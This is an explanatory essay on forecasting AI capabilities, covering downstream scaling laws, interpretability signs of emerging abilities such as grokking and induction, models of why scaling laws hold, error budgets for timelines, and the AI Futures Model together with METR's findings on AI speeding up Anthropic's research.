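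Learning an answer format is a modest ability, and nobody can afford to train the largest models 80 times to see whether they behave the same way. If they do, even a perfect theory of average performance would only give the odds that the next model has a given ability. This favors forecasting with probabilities over extrapolating confidently or refusing to give numbers.

### Can developers predict test scores?

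Researchers have also tried to predict test scores directly, with results that seem to conflict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that Samir Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024. They checked whether each score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and only 18 (39%) did. The other tasks included some where larger models did worse and some where scores rose and fell or showed no trend.

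Small choices in how a study is set up can change what it concludes about loss and ability. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their loss on the same text. On a test of conversational questions, switching that shared text from web pages to computer code reversed which training text appeared better. A test of common sense showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, partly because the studies used different numbers of answer choices.

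Five months later, a team at Apple reached almost the opposite conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion weights, and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. They found that a simple law described the scores well:

−ln Q = A / Cᵅ

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero. C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants that differ between tests. Suppose a model scores 30% and one trained with ten times the computing power scores 50%. The value of −ln Q falls from 1.20 to 0.69, which is 0.58 times as large. Under the law, each further tenfold increase in computing power multiplies −ln Q by 0.58 again, giving scores of 67% and then 79%.

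The 30-token example has the same form. There, −ln of the success rate Q equals 30 times the loss per token, so if that loss falls as a power law in compute, −ln Q does too. This resemblance makes the law less mysterious, though Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to explain why it works, and real tests mix questions of many kinds.

To test it, they fitted the constants on smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error was about two percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points. Predicting the loss first and then converting it into a score gave errors about three times as large, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second. So developers may forecast scores more accurately without predicting the loss first.

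Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score developers can achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute and the methods of the day. For each of six tests, they used data from thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to draw a curve that 98% of models should fall below. They then checked whether the curve from one period still held for models from the next.

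On four of the six tests, 96% to 100% of the newer models scored below the old curve, within two percentage points of the 98% target. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a flat line that ignored computing power missed the target by an average of only 3.6 percentage points across all six tests, compared with 2.2 for the curves. Most of the periods also lasted only three months. A longer check of 2,400 additional models released up to March 2026 is more convincing, as the best scores mostly stayed below the curves. The main exception was mathematics, where developers kept getting higher scores from the same computing power.

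### Predicting from a few common factors

Training many models just to fit a curve is expensive, and a developer's own series usually contains only a few sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead collected the scores of 77 models that others had already trained. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trains in the same way at different sizes.

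Models that do well on one standard test tend to do well on others. Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for a few common factors, each a weighted combination of test scores, that would account for most of the differences between models. One factor, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. A second factor, which emphasised reasoning, and a third, for programming, brought the total to about 97%.

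They then linked these factors to computing power and to harder tasks:

S = θ log C + ν

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β·S + a))

S stands for a model's three factors and C for the computing power used to train it. The constants θ and ν are specific to each model family and describe how efficiently its developer turns computing power into ability. The constants β and a are specific to each task but the same for all families, so data from different developers' models can help fit the same curve.

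With this method, Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The apparent jumps in performance turned out to be steep but smooth curves. Such a curve looks like a sudden leap when there are only five models across a huge range of sizes, because none of them falls on the slope. Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, using data from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They published their fitted curves in advance, in May 2024, and by September these had also held up on new models, including the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

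These results are impressive, but they don't show when an ability will arrive. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, which is hard to measure, from its own scores on simpler tests, which were available only once the model existed. Forecasting a date also requires predicting the common factors of future models, and the next model family may have different values of θ and ν. When Zhang and colleagues extracted similar factors from their data, only the first clearly rose with computing power. So computing power may predict a future model's general level fairly well but its particular strengths poorly.

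### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict arises because the two teams were trying to predict different things. Gadre and colleagues found clear trends in the average across many tasks, while Lourie and colleagues examined the same tasks individually and found that most were irregular. Both can be right, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an average. If the predictions for 46 tasks were each typically off by ten points, with independent errors, the predicted average would typically be off by only about 1.5 points.

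*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, an informal analysis from May 2022, shows that recent improvement on a task may do little to help predict the next improvement. It compared the performance gain on each task from a small to a medium model with the gain from the medium model to a large one. For Google's PaLM, the first gain explained only 4% of the variation in the second. For DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, the correlation was about zero.

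Commenters on the post blamed noisy data, small numbers of questions and models that were still guessing. The author replied that noise alone should make the correlation negative. If the medium model gets lucky on a task, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. Real differences between tasks push the other way, since a task that improves easily should do so twice. If each task improved at its own steady pace, the covariance of the two gains would be

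variance of the true gains − variance of the noise in the medium model's score

which is zero when the two terms are equal. It would be a strange coincidence for them to cancel in every comparison, and the author had no explanation. Still, three models per task are too few to tell a steep S-shaped curve from an unpredictable one. The finding is a good reason not to extend the last gain on a single task, but weaker evidence that AI progress as a whole is unpredictable.

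The teams also differed in how much they held constant. Krajewski and colleagues used one design and one training recipe, and when they switched to a body of text with little code or mathematics, performance in those subjects fell towards chance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of different sizes fell on a single curve from loss to test scores, even when developers stretched a limited supply of text in different ways. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a similar pattern across model designs, but the link weakens if the mixture of training text changes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in what they can do.

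A developer planning the next model in a series can keep the data and methods fixed, but developers will change both many times before 2035, so an outsider forecasting AI that far ahead cannot treat them as fixed.

Finally, the studies differ in when prediction begins. In their main test, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above some amount of computing power that varies by task. Lourie and colleagues, by contrast, counted tasks with a sudden breakthrough as irregular. A law fitted only to runs that already show some success can help predict how quickly an ability will improve, but not when the first successes will come. Ruan and colleagues came closer to predicting that, since some of the models they used were only slightly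 better than guessing, but they still needed a faint sign of the ability.

Even the successful tests extrapolated over only a small increase in computing power. The largest model in the Apple study used roughly an eighth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. An error of two points over a 6.7-fold increase in computing power is excellent for planning the next model, but it gives little assurance about models trained with a thousand times as much.

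### What happens after pretraining

Pretraining loss has also become a less complete guide to what a model can do, because developers now do much more to a model after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. Two products built from the same pretrained model have the same pretraining loss, even if their later training and abilities are very different.

The size of this effect depends on the subject. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were already close to the best attainable scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies heavily on knowledge, but far below them in difficult mathematics and in following instructions. They also estimated that, over the period they studied, the best attainable score for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% in difficult mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Later training probably explains much of the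 difference between the two subjects, but not all of the gains, since developers also improved the text they used and trained small models on more of it.

Training loss predicts what a model can do even less reliably when the model gets extra computing power at the time of use. A model can try a problem many times, and if a program can check the answers, one success is enough. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% with ten attempts and 99.5% with 50, without any change in the weights or the loss. Changes to the surrounding software can also raise a score without retraining, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

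Progress can still be predictable when developers train models further after pretraining or people give them more computing power in use. On a set of programming problems, Krajewski and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts, and fell faster for models with more training. Their predictions for larger models and more attempts were off by less than three percentage points on average. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how much writing out their reasoning before answering would help stronger models solve school mathematics problems. But besides the loss, a forecaster using these formulas has to know how developers will train the model after pretraining and how much computing power people will give it when they use it.

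One way round this is to extrapolate a measure of finished systems, such as METR's time horizons, which already include the effects of later training and tools. But, as Marcus pointed out, METR's chart does not show how developers made the gains. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for newer models that exceed the old limits more often than expected, which would suggest that developers had found a better method. However, this sign would appear only after the models with the new abilities already existed.

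## What understanding a model's internals would add to a forecast

Tests usually reveal a new ability only after some model has it. Researchers who could follow what happens inside a model during training might see the ability forming earlier. A better understanding of models could also explain why scaling laws hold and where they stop holding, and reveal abilities that a finished model has but does not show. All of this would help forecasters, with notice ranging from a few weeks to possibly years.

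### Progress behind a flat test score

Researchers understand grokking better than any other abrupt jump. Grokking is the sudden success that Burda and Edwards stumbled on when they left training runs going. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside a small network when it occurs, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. The network saw the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised those but failed on the rest until about its 10,000th pass through the training examples, when its accuracy on new sums climbed to nearly 100%.

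The finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a total that passes a full turn comes back round to the start, as it does on a clock. The score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the numbers to add, and w sets how far the angle turns for each unit. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The network uses five values of w, which give five waves that reinforce one another at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five waves, the network did no better than guessing.

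Once the researchers knew the network's method, they could go back and track how it had developed. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while an ability forms. Restricted loss is the network's error when it is limited to the five waves. Excluded loss is its error on the training sums when the waves are removed. Removing them has little effect on a network that has only memorised its answers, but greatly increases the error of one that has come to rely on them.

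The network memorised answers until about epoch 1,400. For the next 8,000 epochs the ordinary loss stayed flat on both old and new sums, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, because the network was gradually switching to the rotation method. The loss on new sums dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Test scores therefore gave no sign of the ability for most of the time it was forming.

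Grokking involves training on the same few examples thousands of times, but *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar build-up in models that saw their training data only once. These models gradually learned internal features that had no visible effect on their performance, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

This is good evidence that a sudden jump can have a gradual cause, but it is not yet a forecast. Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to learn what to measure, and they acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs has this weakness, because researchers find a mechanism in a trained model and then trace it back through copies saved during training.

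### A forecast made in advance

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the arrival of induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A model that has read "A B C" and later reads "A B" should predict "C". Transformers do this with attention heads, components that choose which earlier words to draw on. A previous-token head records which word came before each word. An induction head uses this record to find the last time the current word appeared, and copies what followed it. Since the induction head depends on the previous-token head, Howe used the formation of the previous-token head as an early sign of induction.

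Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The warnings came in almost the same order across runs as induction did, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median warning came 975 steps before induction appeared, about 15% of training.

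A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well when Howe chose the best threshold for it in hindsight. But its median warning was only 50 steps, while the previous-token head gave nearly 20 times as much notice. In the worst case, the loss rule's warning came 25 steps too late. This comparison is the most direct evidence so far that looking inside a model can improve a forecast.

To check for false alarms, Howe trained 15 more models that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm.

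Howe then published a fixed rule, that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and trained new models to test it. The forecast was right for all 10 models with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and for 9 out of 10 with a new artificial language. There were again no false alarms.

Howe next tried to make the rule fail. In the first two languages, looking at the previous word helped only with copying. Howe built another in which it also helped to predict the next word directly, so that a previous-token head would form whether or not the model could learn induction. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn it. A stricter rule, which Howe had specified before the test, gave the alarm only when the head had formed and the model had also begun to copy a little. It gave no false alarms on those ten models. On ten others that did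 learn induction, it predicted exactly the order in which they learned it, with a median warning of 1,900 steps.

The fixed delay of 975 steps eventually failed too. When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the gap between the alarm and the ability grew by a factor of 2.27. But across 80 runs, the alarm tended to come about 84% of the way to the ability's arrival, so a forecaster can estimate when the ability will arrive by multiplying the alarm time by 1.19. In a third blind test, at another new learning rate, an interval based on this ratio contained the actual arrival time for all five models.

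Howe's tests were unusually strict for this field, but they were small. A method that was right only three times in four would still get ten out of ten about 6% of the time. One person did all the work on a single graphics card and registered the predictions in a personal public archive, without a third party. Howe also found that the previous-token head came first in three families of public language models. But five series of models in one family all acquired induction at about the same point in training, so Howe could not use them to test whether the method predicts differences between runs.

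The larger problem is that Howe already knew what to look for, because researchers had identified the parts of induction in 2022. Nobody knows what forms inside a model shortly before it can plan a research project. The failure in the third language also shows that a plausible warning sign can mislead badly when it has another use. A company that trains its largest model once also has no similar runs on which to calibrate an alarm.

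Even a perfect alarm of this kind would do little to improve a long-range forecast. If the 84% figure held for a three-month training run and a dangerous ability appeared at the very end, the alarm would come about two weeks earlier. That might give the developer time to stop the run, but it wouldn't help with a forecast for 2035, which concerns models that nobody has started to train.

### Why scaling laws hold

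A theory of training might make longer-range forecasts possible and reveal a limit that no trend shows, as Carnot's theory did for steam engines. Simon and colleagues hope for such a theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would use a network's design, data and training rule to calculate overall quantities such as the loss, much as physicists calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

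Parts of a theory of how networks learn already exist. If theorists simplify a network so that each layer only multiplies and adds, they can sometimes calculate exactly how it learns. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later, often in abrupt steps. Theory also gives developers scaling rules that, when chosen correctly, let them find a good learning rate on a small model and use it for a much larger one.

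Theorists still don't know why loss follows a power law. Predicting the exponents is one of ten open problems that Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve within a decade. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, October 2026) still described explanations from first principles as limited even in simple settings.

The most concrete advance concerns how loss falls as the amount of training text grows. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly related. A model needs a lot of text to tell such a weak relationship from chance. Suppose the strength of the relationship falls with distance n as n^(−β), while the noise in a sample of P tokens shrinks as 1/√P. The model can then use relationships up to a distance that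 grows as P^(1/(2β)). Suppose also that the avoidable uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−γ) when a model can use the previous n tokens. Putting the two together, the avoidable loss falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

In a collection of simple stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ at 0.325 and β at 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles the exponent was 0.141, which means that ten times as much text removes about 28% of the avoidable loss. Both predictions matched the loss of models trained on those texts without being adjusted to fit.

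The prediction succeeded, but it did not come from the text alone. Counting every long sequence of words is impractical, so Cagnetta and colleagues used trained models to estimate γ. They tested the theory only over distances of a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an account that covers both loss and abilities. They suppose that predicting text takes a very long list of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given one or not. Models learn the most frequently useful ones first. If the usefulness of the kth skill on the list falls as k^(−(α+1)), the share of cases that depend on skills beyond the nth falls roughly as n^(−α). A model that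 has learned the first n skills makes avoidable errors only in those cases, so

avoidable loss ∝ n^(−α)

A model learns each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that the average loss falls smoothly. This would explain how loss can be predictable despite the abrupt abilities that researchers have argued about since 2022.

Michaud and colleagues first built a task that works this way. It combined 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each puzzle dropped suddenly, generally earlier for the more common puzzles, while the overall loss followed a power law.

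The evidence from language models is much weaker. In one family of models, loss fell with size at an exponent of 0.083, which implies that the usefulness of skills falls with an exponent of −1.08. To check this, Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 predictions by a small model into groups that seemed to rely on the same weights, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes gave an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On most tokens, loss fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several skills, but concede that learning may simply be gradual.

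Later work supports parts of the account. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in subtask frequency from a model of the data, but suggests that networks learn many subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the account can accurately predict how fast loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

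If the account were right, forecasters could use a skill's rarity to estimate when models would learn it. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. Suppose models have just learned one skill, and another would help a tenth as often. With an exponent of 0.083, the rarer skill lies about 8.4 times further down the list, so a model would need about 8.4 times as many weights to reach it and ten times as much text to see enough examples. Training that model would take about 84 times the computing power. If developers quadrupled the computing power of their training runs every year, models would learn the rarer skill a little over three years later.

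This idea comes closer than any other in this research to what a forecaster wants, but it has serious problems. Nobody knows how to count the places in a body of text where the ability to run a company would help predict the next word. Skills may also build on one another, so that a model learns a rare one quickly once it has the skills it combines. And instead of waiting for a rare skill to turn up in internet text, developers can now write thousands of exercises for it and use reinforcement learning, which could make the three-year estimate wrong within months.

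### Abilities that a finished model does not show

A forecast also needs an estimate of what models can do now, and tests may put that estimate too low. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points when it could keep its notes. The network that learned to add on a clock is a clearer example. By epoch 9,400 it still did badly on new sums, but it had formed a general method, and its restricted loss showed that progress.

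Developers can hide an ability unintentionally. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, so a test after such training can underestimate what the model knows. Researchers had more success filtering text related to biological hazards out of the training data, and the resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights, did not acquire the knowledge.

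Examining a model's internals could help show whether it lacks an ability or has it but does not use it. One method is to train a small program, called a probe, to read information from the model's internal values. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains that this can mislead, because the model may never use the information the probe finds, or the probe may have computed the answer itself.

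A stricter method is to change the computation and see how the output changes. For example, researchers can run a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, save the values at one component and insert them into a run about the Colosseum. If the model now places the Colosseum in Paris instead of Rome, the component helps the model recall locations. Such tests work for single facts and simple procedures. Nobody has a test that would show whether a model could manage a six-month project with the right setup.

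For now, methods that don't examine a model's internals may be more useful to forecasters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Snell and colleagues, who gave small models extra training on a task. The ability to do the task then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have, and the size of this shift helped to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained without the extra step but with up to four times as much computing power. Jones and colleagues studied rare harmful responses, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. From a small sample of requests, they could estimate the risk of such responses across up to a thousand times as many requests.

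A hidden ability makes the dates in a forecast too late. If better tools or instructions would make a model's 80% time horizon four times as long, the model is two doublings ahead of its measured level. Every date in a forecast based on the measured horizon should then be eight months earlier if the horizon doubles every four months, or 14 months earlier if it doubles every seven. That error is substantial if the forecast date is 2028 but minor if it is 2040.

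Few AI researchers expected models to become transparent soon. In a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the choices of typical leading systems. Explaining individual choices is probably easier than listing everything a model could do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives little reason to think the researchers were too pessimistic. It warns that the gap between what models do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow, and reports that nobody has yet shown a complete system for monitoring and correcting training at scale.

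### How much narrower a timeline could become

Suppose a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive has four independent sources of error. The standard deviations below are invented, and each is the typical error in the date that one source would cause by itself.

| Source of error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Investment | 2 years |
| Algorithms | 3 years |
| Link from test scores to real ability | 5 years |
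| Deployment | 3 years |

Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2² + 3² + 5² + 3²) = √47 ≈ 6.9 years

If a better understanding of models halved the error in the link from scores to ability, the total would be

√(2² + 3² + 2.5² + 3²) = √28.25 ≈ 5.3 years

On a bell curve, the 80% interval would shrink from about 18 years to 14. Completely removing any one of the other errors would shrink it less, because squaring gives the largest error the most weight. But even perfect knowledge of the link would leave a standard deviation of 4.7 years, since studying a network cannot show how much investors will spend or how quickly hospitals will change their procedures.

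The errors may not be independent. If test scores turned out to exaggerate what AI can do, disappointed investors might also spend less, and both errors would delay the date. If all four errors moved together, they would add up to 13 years, and halving the error in the link would reduce the total to 10.5 years.

The step from a time horizon to transformative AI deserves the largest margin of error because forecasters have so little experience of it. Farmer and Lafond extended trends without any information about their causes, so the errors they measured already include the effect of not knowing those causes. Someone who takes an error range from such a record and then widens it because nobody understands AI counts the same ignorance twice. But there is no record of errors for the step to transformative AI, because nobody has yet seen such a forecast come true, so forecasters should add extra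 width for their ignorance there.

Nothing researchers have achieved so far would halve this error. Howe's alarm concerns the last part of a training run, and Cagnetta and colleagues predict only loss. An account like Michaud and colleagues' could halve it if someone found a way to measure how rare an economically important skill is and how developers' own training data changes its frequency.

### Whether ignorance widens both tails equally

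A standard deviation measures early and late errors the same way, which does not suit a date that cannot be in the past. With Ord's median of 12 years and a standard deviation of 6.9 years, a bell curve would give a 4% chance that transformative AI had already arrived.

It is more realistic to treat the rate of progress as the uncertain quantity. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to arrive in five years, after ten more doublings of some measure at six months each. If each doubling takes three months instead, AI will arrive two and a half years early, and if each takes a year, it will arrive five years late. The late error is twice as large even though the forecaster is equally unsure in both directions.

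Ignorance can still raise the chances of very early and very late arrival equally. The lognormal curve that matches Ord's figures gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years and a 10% chance of a wait longer than 48 years. If the forecaster knew enough to halve the curve's spread on a log scale, each figure would fall to about 0.5%. So in this example, ignorance makes both outcomes about 20 times as likely. Citing ignorance only as a reason to expect a long wait is the safe uncertainty fallacy.

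However, some gaps in knowledge can shift a forecast mainly in one direction. Hidden abilities make an early date more likely, because a model that has them is already more capable than its scores show. A late date is more likely if models do worse at real work than their scores on tidy tests suggest. Cagnetta and colleagues describe a gap that could shift the forecast in either direction. Their theory seems to imply that the structure of language limits how fast any model of a broad class can learn from text, which would slow progress as text runs short. But on some artificial data, an older type of network learns from fewer examples than transformers do, so they think an undiscovered design might also learn faster from real text.

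No one has measured which of these effects is largest, so a forecaster can start by widening both ends of the forecast's range by the same ratio. They can then shift the curve for each specific gap they have evidence for, but not merely because nobody understands these models. For example, evidence that extra tools regularly double a model's time horizon would justify moving the whole curve earlier by one doubling time.

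## What could break the trend

How soon better models arrive depends on researchers, money and chips, and increasingly on how much AI contributes to AI research. Even a complete explanation of today's models would not be enough to predict this. A change in any of these factors can speed up progress or slow it down, and the latest big change in the trend was an acceleration.

### The change of pace after 2024

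METR's time horizons have doubled faster among models released since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to the old one. Todd often forecast progress halfway between the two trends, which turned out to be too slow because progress stayed on the faster one.

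Forecasting a rate between the slower and faster trends was reasonable at the time. If one trend doubles every seven months and another every four, the faster one is ahead by a factor of only 1.6 after six months, 2.4 after a year, and about 6 after two years. If a single measurement can be off by a factor of two in either direction, the gap takes about a year to stand out. Any noisy series will also contain some stretch that looks unusually fast.

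Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by contrast, treated the lack of atypically fast progress in 2025 as a reason to expect later dates. It concluded that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough that broke the trend.

Much of the progress after GPT-4 came from new ways of training, so even a full account of that model's internals would not have been enough to forecast it. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was little better at predicting text than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If so, nearly all the company's progress between the two models came from what it did after pre-training. Pre-training then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that this pattern may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

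### How the AI Futures Model works

If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results can speed it up further, and a trend fitted to the past will give dates that are too late. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, built the AI Futures Model to forecast this feedback and estimate when AI will reach several milestones. One is Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. Another is Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

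The model tracks effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better methods. A forecaster sets how much effective compute a milestone requires. The model then simulates how research increases effective compute and how the resulting AI speeds up research, first by writing code and later by choosing which experiments are worth running (a skill the group calls research taste).

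Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also give a much simpler version that leaves out the feedback. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If uplift is now u, and the part above 1 doubles every T months, it will reach a target U after

T × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

months. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. That makes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The table changes one of these estimates at a time, using other figures that the group discusses.

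| Estimate changed | Source of the new figure | Arrival of Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Uplift is 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | Trend in the staff surveys, adjusted | November 2027 |
| Target is 32 | Median in the full model | September 2028 |

The largest differences come from estimates of today's uplift, or how much AI already helps people with their work. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, while METR thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. The two estimates put the milestone 20 months apart, even with the same assumptions about the future.

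### How the dates moved in 2026

When the group launched the AI Futures Model at the end of 2025, the new model put full coding automation about three years later than the previous one had. The forecasts then became earlier. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, they moved them again, to November 2027 and January 2030 respectively. Lifland was much less certain than Kokotajlo. His 80% interval in August ended in October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

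In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a ratio scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.)

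Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. All the authors now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. *Quickly, There's No Time* gives Lifland's previous median as about 2030.

An outcome to which a model gave such a low probability is evidence against the model as well as for early dates. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They kept the same model and discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate, which left a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When they also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. This filtering only selects from futures the model can produce, so it cannot correct an assumption they all share.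 Simpler extrapolations, most of which left out further feedback, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

### What critics say about the model

Much of the criticism of the group's forecasts concerns the assumption that doublings of the time horizon will get shorter. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

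4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so the forecast reaches any target, however distant, within 40 months. The date depends mostly on the 10%, which nobody can measure reliably from a few years of data.

In their August update, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that people strongly disagree about this assumption and that it can produce vastly different predictions. They also conceded that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, so they added two other ways of setting the milestone, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only mildly encouraging, because better models raise time horizons, uplift and revenue together, and the same people chose the thresholds.

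Second Thoughts objected instead that the group's favourable score for *AI 2027* came largely from test results and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. An author replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's forecast. But revenue shows that customers find AI useful, which doesn't establish that it makes research faster. METR's findings at Anthropic are a much better reply.

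No one outside the group has validated the model against a record of results. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the core assumptions of such models, as they do with climate models.

### How much AI speeds up research

If METR's estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

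Some progress comes from training with more computing power, which was not growing any faster than before. Better methods therefore have to make up the whole difference. If they normally account for a share s of progress, doubling the total requires them to improve

(1 + s)/s

times as fast. That is 3 times if s is one half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds, which matches Cotra's range. To allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate, she continues with a range of 2 to 3.

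Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and their experiments matter equally, so the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Making methods improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so her very uncertain estimate is about 10 times as much labour. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

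The doubling is also uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR measured it with an index of test scores on tasks that are easy to check, and warned that this could exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR was confident that training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

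Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the evidence could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much.

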